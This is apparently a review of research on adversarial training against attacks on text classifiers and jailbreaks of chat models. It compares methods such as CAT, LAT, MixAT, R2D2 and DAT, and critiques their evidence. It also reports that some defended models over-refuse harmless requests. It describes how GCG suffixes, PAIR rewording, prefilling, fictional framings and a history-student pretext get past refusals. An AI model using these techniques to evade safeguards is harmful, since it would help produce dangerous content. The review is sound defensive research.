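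Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, got a more hopeful result with a different training method. They altered 10% of the training texts with TextFooler, once, before training began. Instead of training on these texts with their labels, SemRoDe adds a penalty for the distance between the original texts as a group and the altered ones as a group:

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\varphi(h)] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(h')] \big\rVert^2$$

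Here $h$ is the vector for an original text and $h'$ is the vector for an altered one. The function $\varphi$ maps each vector into a larger space, where two groups have the same average only if they have the same distribution. The penalty does not use the labels of the altered texts, so a text whose meaning has changed does less harm than in ordinary adversarial training. But the penalty also does not stop the vector of an altered negative review from moving towards those of positive reviews.

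Formento and colleagues tested BERT on Movie Reviews with changes not used in training. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent. The last two columns are for word swaps with different search methods.

| Training | Inserted characters | Inserted punctuation | Word swaps, beam search | Word swaps, full greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.0 | 36.0 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| On TextFooler examples, with labels | 45.8 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
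| SemRoDe | 58.8 | 51.0 | 28.2 | 27.4 |

Again, ordinary adversarial training on word swaps gave no protection against inserted characters or punctuation. SemRoDe raised accuracy by 10.8 points against inserted characters and by 15.0 points against inserted punctuation.

Gains this large on 500 test texts are unlikely to come from the choice of texts. But Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, and robustness can vary by several points between training runs. SemRoDe also kept the first 11 layers of the model fixed during training, while the methods it was compared with did not, so some of the gain may come from the fixed layers rather than the new penalty. Formento and colleagues suggest that altered texts of different kinds end up in the same region of the model's internal space, away from ordinary text, so closing the gap for one kind helps with others. Running ordinary adversarial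 training with the same layers fixed would help check this explanation.

### Changing the search or the rules

An attacker can also keep the same kind of change and vary the search method or the constraints. SemRoDe resisted new kinds of change better than it resisted a new search method. Its training examples came from the usual greedy search, which ranks the words only once. In the main experiment, it kept 39.0% accuracy against TextFooler with that search, compared with 13.8% for ordinary BERT.

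Beam search, which develops several altered versions of a text at once, lowered SemRoDe's accuracy to 28.2%. Full greedy search, which considers changes throughout the text at every step, lowered it to 27.4%. Both searches are more thorough than the original search, but beam search did no better than the original against ordinary BERT, so thoroughness can't fully explain the drops. Part of SemRoDe's protection seems to depend on the order in which the training attack replaced words. Formento and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend training on examples with substitutions in more varied positions and orders.

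Limits on the attacker matter even more for defences that try to undo misspellings. Pruthi and colleagues put a spelling corrector in front of the classifier, and a later method, robust encoding, gives a word and its likely misspellings the same code. Both looked effective in tests where the attacker had to leave the first and last letters of each word alone, skip words with fewer than four letters, change no word twice and use only lowercase English letters.

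Research on reading supports some of these rules, since people can often read a word whose inner letters are scrambled. But a classifier's label for a whole sentence can depend on a word that the reader barely needs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer with all five rules, then dropped them one at a time. The table gives Charmer's success rates in per cent, with up to ten edits per sentence.

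| Rule dropped | Spelling corrector | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Change no word twice | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Skip short words | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Leave the last letter alone | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| Leave the first letter alone | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| All five | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Robust encoding went from nearly perfect protection to nearly none when the attacker could use one more kind of character. Neither defence trains the classifier on adversarial examples, so this result doesn't show that adversarial training is equally fragile. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising against character edits. But they tested it with only a single edit allowed, and with ten edits Charmer fooled the undefended model every time. A certificate covering all possible edits up to a given number would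 be stronger evidence than any such test.

### Training a toxicity filter on one attack or five

If protection mostly stays within one family of attacks, the obvious remedy is to train on several. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, tried this on classifiers that detect abusive language. Their attack, ToxicTrap, takes toxic texts that the classifier catches and alters them until the classifier labels them harmless. It can replace words with synonyms, insert, delete or swap characters, and substitute look-alike characters.

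The main experiment used a classifier that sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. Bespalov and colleagues trained one version on ToxicTrap and another on five other attacks adapted to the same goal: A2T, TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. Recall is the share of texts in a class that the classifier labels correctly. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the classifier's labels that are correct. Both scores are averages over the three classes, measured on unaltered tweets.

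| Training | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.23% | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| On ToxicTrap | 11.17% | 0.738 | 0.723 |
| On five other attacks | 6.08% | 0.685 | 0.641 |

Training on five other attacks appeared to protect better against ToxicTrap than training on ToxicTrap itself. The difference was about 100 of the roughly 2,000 tweets attacked. However, the paper's appendix lists the 11.17% figure under a variant of ToxicTrap that ranks words differently. The five-attack version also trained on more adversarial examples, so the comparison can't show whether the variety of attacks or the number of examples made the difference.

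Bespalov and colleagues call ToxicTrap unseen for the second version, but little about it was new:

| Part of ToxicTrap | Training attack with the same part |
|---|---|
| Inserted, deleted, swapped and look-alike characters | TextBugger |
| A word's 20 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | A2T |
| Same part of speech | A2T, TextFooler |
| Sentence similarity of at least 0.84 | TextFooler |
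| At most 10% of words changed | A2T |
| Greedy search, important words first | All five |

TextBugger alone permits every kind of change that ToxicTrap does, though with five neighbours per word instead of 20. The remaining difference is that ToxicTrap ranks words by replacing each with an unknown-word marker, but the ranking method associated with PWWS also uses such replacements. The result shows that a model can resist a new combination of familiar parts. Bespalov and colleagues likewise suggest that an unseen attack may share patterns with those used in training.

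Their appendix describes a stricter test, in which they train on all but one attack and treat the missing one as unseen, but it gives no scores. The unseen attack would still overlap heavily with those used in training. They acknowledge this for TextFooler, because training without it still includes A2T, which uses the same embedding. Leaving out both character-based attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, would be more informative.

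The lower recall is a drawback for a filter, but how much it matters is hard to judge from the average, which gives each class equal weight even though only 145 of the test tweets are hateful. If all the loss were in that class, the fall from 0.710 to 0.641 would mean that the classifier mislabelled about 30 more hateful tweets, and it might have labelled many of those as offensive instead of letting them through.

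The training examples also allow a shortcut like the one Jia and Liang found. Every adversarial example was a toxic tweet, because the attacks only try to make toxic text look harmless. Misspellings and odd synonyms therefore became more common in toxic training texts than in harmless ones. A classifier could resist ToxicTrap by treating misspellings and odd synonyms as signs of toxicity, without recognising the abuse in the tweet. One could test for this by misspelling harmless tweets and counting how many the classifier flags.

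Adversarial training may also work better on tweets than on other text. On comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, training on ToxicTrap lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.27% to 60.28% for a classifier with two labels, and from 98.75% to 71.70% for one that can give a comment several labels. Bespalov and colleagues report no results on these comments for training on five attacks.

None of the five training attacks adds sentences, but in *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) got hateful messages past toxicity detectors in seven languages by adding positive words or sentences at the end. Their attack would be a much better test of whether training on five attacks protects against a sixth.

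## Does training on altered word vectors protect against altered text?

Since a shifted word vector usually corresponds to no word, it is unclear why embedding-space training should help against attackers, who can only type.

Swapping a word for a synonym usually moves its vector much further than the small shifts used in training. If every word vector has length 1, two vectors with a cosine similarity of $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so a synonym with a similarity of 0.8 is 0.63 away. A shift of at most 0.05 reaches only words with a similarity above 0.998, and most words have no neighbour that close.

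Training on small shifts could still protect against a word swap, because it shifts every word at once. Suppose a model's output depends equally on 20 words. Twenty shifts of 0.05, each in its most damaging direction, can then move the output as far as a shift of $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ in a single word, which is more than the 0.63 needed to reach the synonym. A model that withstands the small shifts should therefore also withstand the swap if its output changes roughly in proportion to the shift, but that may not hold over a distance of 0.63.

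### Results for classifiers

Altinisik and colleagues ran four word-swapping attacks on BERT after ordinary training and after each of the two kinds of embedding-space training, LDS and PGD-AT. The table gives each attack's success rate in per cent.

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, LDS | IMDB, PGD-AT | MR, ordinary | MR, LDS | MR, PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
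| A2T | 59.5 | 56.9 | 43.0 | 33.8 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| BAE | 68.8 | 66.5 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 55.3 | 52.9 |
| PSO | 46.4 | 70.8 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Average | 63.8 | 71.4 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 60.5 |

On average, both methods made BERT easier to fool on IMDB and changed little on MR, but they had opposite effects on different attacks. PGD-AT protected against A2T better than training on A2T itself did in the same laboratory. However, PSO's success rate on IMDB rose by about 20 points or more with either method, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance.

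A2T's strict limits keep its examples closer to the original text than those of the other attacks. The results would make sense if the training had reduced BERT's sensitivity only near the original vectors. Altinisik and colleagues instead attribute LDS's poor results to noisy labels, because many reviews mix praise and criticism. But the smoothing term in LDS ignores the labels, so noisy labels should hurt PGD-AT more.

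Li and colleagues got much better results from embedding-space training. On IMDB, TextFooler fooled ordinary BERT in 88.8% of attempts, compared with 72.3% after training with PGD-K and 68.3% with FreeLB. They also varied the radius, the largest shift the training allows. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, where ordinary BERT scored 19.1%.

| Radius | PGD-K | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
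| 0.01 | 21.8 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| No limit | 45.2 | 45.8 |

PGD-K barely helped at the smallest radius. Larger shifts roughly doubled its accuracy under attack and kept accuracy on unaltered text at about 95%. The last two rows are identical because each step moves the vectors by a fixed amount $\alpha$, so $t$ steps can't move them further than $t\alpha$. With no other limit, the number of steps sets the size of the shift. Robustness peaked at 10 steps for PGD-K and 30 for FreeLB, then declined. But larger shifts didn't help FreeLB against BERT-Attack, where its accuracy was 43.6% at the smallest radius and 42.5% with no limit.

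Altinisik and colleagues used a much smaller radius, 0.003, which could explain why their models gained so little. It doesn't explain why TextFooler and PSO became more successful, since a shift too small to matter should leave the model unchanged.

Reported radii also differ for the same method. Li and colleagues cite 0.01 as a typical value for FreeLB, while *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses 0.15 to 0.6 and attributes those values to the original FreeLB paper.

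### Continuous adversarial training of chat models

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested whether shifted vectors can protect chat models against jailbreaks. Their main method, CAT, works as follows:

1. The program takes a harmful request, a harmful answer to it, and the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. It shifts the vectors of the request's tokens (words or pieces of words) in ten steps, each in a direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. In the models with 7 billion parameters, each vector can move by 5% to 7.5% of the average vector length.
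3. It updates the model so that, given the shifted vectors, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, seven for each harmful request, to keep it useful.

The loss in step 3 has one part for the refusal and one for the harmful answer. The second part can fall without limit, because the harmful answer can always become less likely. In early experiments this part dominated the training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore give each part almost no effect on training once it is low enough.

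A second version, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations. It aims to raise the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer by a fixed factor relative to the original model. With the setting used for the model Gemma, that factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Raising the odds further increases the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

They tested the models with three text attacks not used in training. GCG uses gradients to choose a string of tokens, often gibberish, that it adds to the end of the request. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks over many generations, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until the target complies. The table gives the attacks' success rates (in per cent) on 40 harmful requests, before and after CAT.

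| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

CAT protected every model against GCG and AutoDAN, but it did not make Phi-3 any more resistant to PAIR, and it made Mistral only slightly more resistant. When Phi-3 was trained with CAPO, all three attacks failed on all 40 requests.

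A control experiment shows that the shifts to the word vectors protected Gemma against GCG. Training with CAPO's loss lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 percentage points with the shifts, but by only 2.5 points, or one request, without them.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resisted shifted vectors and how well they resisted GCG. However, a correlation that high with a p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. Shifts of unlimited size also broke every model.

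CAT also takes less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG's altered prompts. CAT needs 20 passes through the model for each adversarial example, while R2D2 needs 2,570. But CAT lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations out of 10. After CAT, Phi-3 answered only 65% of 40 harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", while the other four models answered at least 95%.

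### Shifting deeper activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network, by shifting the activations that later layers receive. Deeper layers represent more abstract properties of a text, so a small shift there might represent a change in meaning that no small shift of the word vectors could produce. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to protect models against kinds of attack that were left out of training.

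The earlier shifts only made the desired output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024) aimed the shifts at a particular harmful answer, as CAT does. They shifted the word vectors and the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer. They applied the shifts only to the prompt, because the attack aims at the harmful answer and the training uses a different one.

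The table compares this method on Llama 3 with refusal training, which teaches the same refusals without any shifts. It gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
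| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the protection against GCG, unlike in the control experiment on Gemma. The shifts made the clearest difference against PAIR. This comparison can't show what the deeper shifts add, because it has no version with shifted word vectors alone. Sheshadri and colleagues tested such a version of Llama 2, and found that adding the deeper shifts gave the best average robustness.

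The method proved hard to tune, with results depending on the choice of layers, data and shift size. Some jailbreaks still worked on the Llama 3 model, such as posing as a history student who asks about Molotov cocktails and how to make one.

### A theory based on learning from examples

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on shifted word vectors helps against altered text. The explanation is based on in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a rule from examples in its prompt. In the paper's setting, a prompt contains $N$ examples of a linear rule, each with an input $x_i$ and the output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. The rule $w$ changes from prompt to prompt.

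The model is a linear transformer, a simplified network with one attention layer. An embedding matrix first turns each input into a vector. Training shifts these vectors by up to $\varepsilon$, but the attacker at test time alters the inputs themselves, changing the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. This imitates a jailbreak that adds a suffix to a request. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

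$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the embedding matrix stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound.

The simplest case shows what the radius does. If each input is a single number with variance 1 and the prompt has many examples, their solution reduces to

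$$\text{prediction} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2} \times \text{correct answer}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the model predicts 80% of the correct value at a radius of 0.5 and half of it at a radius of 1. This is shrinkage again. It reduces the influence of unaltered examples as well as altered ones, and at a very large radius the model always predicts zero. The $O(1)$ term in the bound does not fall as the radius grows, so the bound allows this kind of error.

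Doubling both $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ leaves the prediction unchanged, so a model could cancel the effect of a larger radius by stretching its embedding. Miyato and colleagues normalised their word vectors to prevent this. The bound can't be used to tell how training changes the singular values, and reducing the maximum error it permits does not guarantee that the actual error falls.

Fu and Wang conclude that their result clearly explains why the method works for real chat models. That goes further than their proof, which covers linear rules, a simplified training loss, a particular starting point, and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input. The proof also doesn't model refusing a request.

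The bound also suggests that an embedding matrix should have no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore add to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values, and call the result ER-CAT. They tested both methods on six models with six attacks. Plain CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations, which supports the earlier findings of Xhonneux and colleagues.

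ER-CAT had mixed results compared with CAT. On Llama 2, it lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of usefulness. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the model's answers beat a reference model's 65.1% of the time, up from 36.7%. On Llama 3.1, that win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

These experiments are a weak test of the theory. Fu and Wang kept the radius at 0.05 throughout, so they didn't test the theory's main prediction. They also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. That difference alone could explain why Vicuna stayed more useful with ER-CAT. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little consistent difference. Comparing ER-CAT with CAT at the same weight of 0.1 would show whether the penalty has any effect.

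### Combining altered text and altered vectors

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) argue in *MixAT* that training on altered vectors alone misses some weaknesses that text attacks exploit. A persuasive rewrite of a request may lie far outside the small region around the original vectors. MixAT therefore first rewrites the request, using persuasion techniques from an attack called PAP, and then shifts the vectors of the rewritten version. By default, half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, and the vectors are shifted in both.

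The table gives success rates against Zephyr in per cent. The last column is the share of 40 requests that succeeded in plain form or with at least one of six attacks.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Shifted vectors (CAT) | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Rewritten requests | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
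| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG examples | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Training on shifted vectors protects well against GCG's suffixes but poorly against PAIR's rewrites, while training on rewritten requests does the reverse. Combining the two removes most of both weaknesses. On the larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT.

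Most of the benefit on Zephyr comes from training on both rewritten requests and altered word vectors, even in separate batches. MixAT combines the two by shifting the vectors of the rewritten requests, which helped most when few batches contained such requests. With rewritten requests in 10% of batches, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests after MixAT and 47.5% after separate training. With them in 70% of batches, separate training did slightly better, with attacks succeeding on 15% of requests compared with 20% for MixAT.

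These figures vary a lot by chance. In the *MixAT* experiments, three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. The difference between CAT and MixAT is too large to be explained by chance, and it remained in a test on 240 requests. At least one of the attacks that need less compute succeeded on 56.2% of those requests after CAT and 6.7% after MixAT.

Models trained with MixAT still refused too many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look harmful, ordinary Zephyr complied 98.8% of the time, while Zephyr models from three MixAT training runs complied 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the time. MixAT reduced Llama 3's compliance from 98.0% to 40.0%, lower than the 48.4% with CAT.

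### Why the results differ

The size of the shift is the explanation with the most direct support, because Li and colleagues varied it while keeping the task and the attacks the same. Their classifiers also gained protection, so the difference between classifiers and chat models does not by itself explain the conflicting results. However, the radii in different papers are hard to compare, because Li and colleagues limit the shift of the whole text, while Xhonneux and colleagues limit the shift of each token separately, relative to the average vector length.

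The evidence on radius from chat models is also confusing. Xhonneux and colleagues say in their main text that larger shifts made Gemma more robust and less useful, but they describe the opposite trend in their appendix.

The task probably matters too. A film-review classifier has to resist attacks on both labels, and a bias towards "negative" makes negative reviews harder to attack but positive ones easier. A chat model can give every harmful request the same refusal, so a bias towards refusal helps against every jailbreak. It only has to recognise that a request is harmful, not work out what the altered text means.

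This advantage depends partly on how researchers define success. Attacks on a classifier count as successful whichever label they change, but jailbreak tests use only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The low compliance on XSTest suggests that some of the measured protection comes from refusing more in general. Refusing more can't explain all of it, because Gemma still answered all 40 of Xhonneux and colleagues' harmless requests after CAT, while GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5%.

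A jailbreak also has to do more than a word swap, because it must produce an answer that a judge recognises as harmful. An attack on a two-label classifier only has to push the model's confidence in the correct label below 50%. GCG searches for a prompt that makes a chosen harmful answer likely, and CAT counters this by training the model to give such answers low probability. PAIR uses only the model's replies and can succeed with any harmful answer, which may be why CAT protects against it less reliably.

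## Do chat models trained against some jailbreaks resist kinds they have not seen?

Two jailbreaks can have almost nothing in common, whereas two attacks on a film-review classifier may differ only in where they find their synonyms. GCG appends an optimised string to the request, while PAIR rewords the request itself. People also place the request inside a framing, such as a role-play, or translate it into a language that the safety training hardly covered.

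*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares five families of attack on seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscation, which disguises the request, succeeded most often overall and had some success on every model. The ranking of the models depended on how the researchers judged success, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

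### Training on one automated attack

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a chat model against GCG alone. GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow for training that needs new prompts at every step. Their method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts and goes on improving them:

1. The program draws eight prompts from the pool and runs five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it now stands.
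2. It updates the model to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.
3. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

They started from the base version of Mistral 7B and made 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight graphics cards. The natural comparison is Zephyr, a chat model built from the same base without adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on the benchmark's standard harmful requests.

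| Attack | Kind | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 84.9 | 1.3 |
| GCG | Optimised string | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG, transferred | String optimised on other models | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Human jailbreaks | Human-written framing | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| AutoDAN | Framing evolved by a program | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| PAIR | Repeated rewording | 69.2 | 57.2 |
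| TAP | Repeated rewording with branches | 84.3 | 78.6 |

Training on GCG stopped the string attacks almost completely and blocked most framings, but it did little against rewording. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that broad protection may require training on several different attacks.

Zephyr complied with 84.9% of harmful requests even without an attack, so R2D2's training had to teach the model basic refusal as well as resistance to attacks. Ordinary refusal training might have given some of the same protection, as it did for Llama 3 in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, but Mazeika and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of training.

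Their results on another set of requests suggest that R2D2 learned to treat an odd string as a reason to refuse, much as Jia and Liang's question-answering model learned to ignore the last sentence. Each of these requests comes with a passage of background, such as a profile of a person. R2D2 complied with 50.6% of them in plain form, but GCG, which adds an odd string, succeeded on only 23.5%, and transferred strings never succeeded. Zephyr complied with 87.7% of the plain requests, and GCG raised that slightly to 91.4%. PAIR and TAP add no such string, and they succeeded against R2D2 on 65.4% and 76.5% of the requests.

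### Short strings and long strings

Even an attacker who uses only strings can make them longer than those used in training. Longer strings tend to be more effective but take longer to produce. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five chat models on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token strings cut attack success by at least 30% in every setting. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

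They argue that robustness depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attacker's string and $M_{\text{train}}$ the length used in training. For an attack of 100 tokens, the square root is 10, so training on 10 tokens gives a ratio of 1 and training on 20 gives 0.5. If the attacker moves to 400 tokens, the square root doubles to 20, and training on 20 tokens brings the ratio back to 1. The attack is four times as long, but the training strings need only be twice as long.

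This does not mean that training on 10 tokens is enough to stop an attack of 100. The proof uses much the same simplified setting as Fu and Wang's later theory, except that the attacker appends $M$ altered examples to the $N$ original ones. The part of the error bound that depends on string length is proportional to

$$N^2 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

With $N = 100$ and $M_{\text{test}} = 100$, this equals 10,000 for a training length of 10. It falls to 1 only when the training length reaches 100, the same length as the attack. The theorem describes how fast the training length must grow to keep the bound constant, but the bound may still be high.

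In the experiments on five real models, GCG's success rate had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the ratio for every model. But a simpler ratio, $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, would probably have correlated about as strongly, since the two ratios have a correlation of 0.96 across the 48 combinations of lengths tested. The results show that longer training strings help and longer attacks are harder to stop, but they are weak evidence that the ratio needs the square root.

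The relation also held less reliably for string attacks not used in training. On Llama 3, the correlation between the ratio and attack success was only 0.26 for BEAST, and there was no correlation for GCQ. Two other attacks rarely succeeded after training, so there was little variation to explain.

Training on strings gave more protection against rewording here than it did in R2D2. With 20-token strings, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5. Training on longer strings did not clearly help further. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in fiction, fell to zero on both models, from 76% on Vicuna and 89% on Qwen2.5. Training against a string attack can therefore protect a model against other families of attack, though the amount of protection varies between experiments.

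### Covering more of the language

Hu and colleagues argue that a model can resist every small change to its training prompts and still fail on an ordinary rewording, because the training prompts cover so little of natural language. They start from the average loss that training ought to reduce:

$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of prompts $x$ and harmful answers $y$ in natural language, and $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ is the highest loss that any allowed shift of the prompt's vectors can cause. Training can fall short of this aim through two sources of error:

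- The approximation error arises because a small set of training prompts represents $q$ poorly.
- The optimisation error arises because the search around each prompt misses the most damaging shift.

In their view, researchers have worked on the optimisation error and neglected the approximation error.

Hu and colleagues similarly divide jailbreak prompts into data-specific and model-specific ones. A data-specific prompt is one that a harmful answer would be likely to follow in natural language generally. Such prompts tend to work on many models, because the models learned from much the same text. Model-specific prompts exploit the quirks of one model and rarely work on others. Hu and colleagues put GCG's strings in this second group, but the division is a matter of degree, since these strings sometimes work on other models too. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, strings that GCG had optimised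 on other models succeeded on 56.4% of standard requests against a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They developed distributional adversarial training (DAT) to reduce both errors. DAT uses a diffusion language model. Most chat models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so it can generate the beginning of a conversation from its end.

1. The program gives the diffusion model a harmful answer and has it generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to that answer.
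2. It tries each prompt on the chat model and keeps the 16 that produce the most harmful replies. With 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, this gives 1,600 training prompts.
3. It shifts the vectors of these prompts and trains the model to refuse, as in continuous adversarial training (CAT).

The table gives the results for Llama 3 as percentages. LAT is the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues, and circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it deals with harmful content. Best-of-N scrambles words and changes letters at random, up to 1,000 times. Inpainting attacks with prompts from a diffusion model. The second-to-last column gives the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and the last column gives the rate of compliance with XSTest's harmless requests.

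| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

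After training with DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests, less than half the rate for the next-best method. On Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the rate was 18% with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from Inpainting, which uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training. By the usual definition, DAT is the only method here that has seen this attack. Against GCG and PAIR, MixAT did slightly better than DAT on Llama 3 and about equally well on Qwen2.5. The harmful requests in the test came from a different benchmark than those in training, so DAT learned more than a list of requests. But Hu and colleagues report no tests of past-tense rewording or translation, which they use to motivate their method.

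Inpainting also benefits from many tries. Hu and colleagues use 1,024 generated prompts and count a request as broken if any of them works. If each request got all 1,024, and each prompt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the attack would break 87% of requests. A 0.04% chance would break about a third. Under these assumptions, both CAT and DAT refuse almost every individual prompt, and DAT fails about a fifth as often as CAT.

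The version without shifts supports the claim that the two errors need separate remedies. Diffusion prompts alone protected well against Inpainting but did little against Best-of-N, which succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding the shifts reduced that rate to zero.

The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped Inpainting on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective and 46% for a single effective prompt per behaviour.

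### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the risk on the generator's prompts, $R_{\text{diff}}$, can lie from the risk on real ones:

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value the loss can have. $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the generator's distribution of prompts for a harmful answer and the real distribution. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompt in common.

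Suppose the loss always lies between −10 and 10, so that $M = 10$, and the model's risk on the generator's prompts is 0. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the risk on real prompts is at most 0.2, which is a useful guarantee. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 10.

The guarantee therefore depends on how well the generator matches real language, which Hu and colleagues assume and do not measure. Total variation is a strict standard for text because it compares exact wordings. If the real prompts and the generated ones are each spread evenly over a million texts and have 100,000 in common, $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, even if the remaining texts differ only in punctuation.

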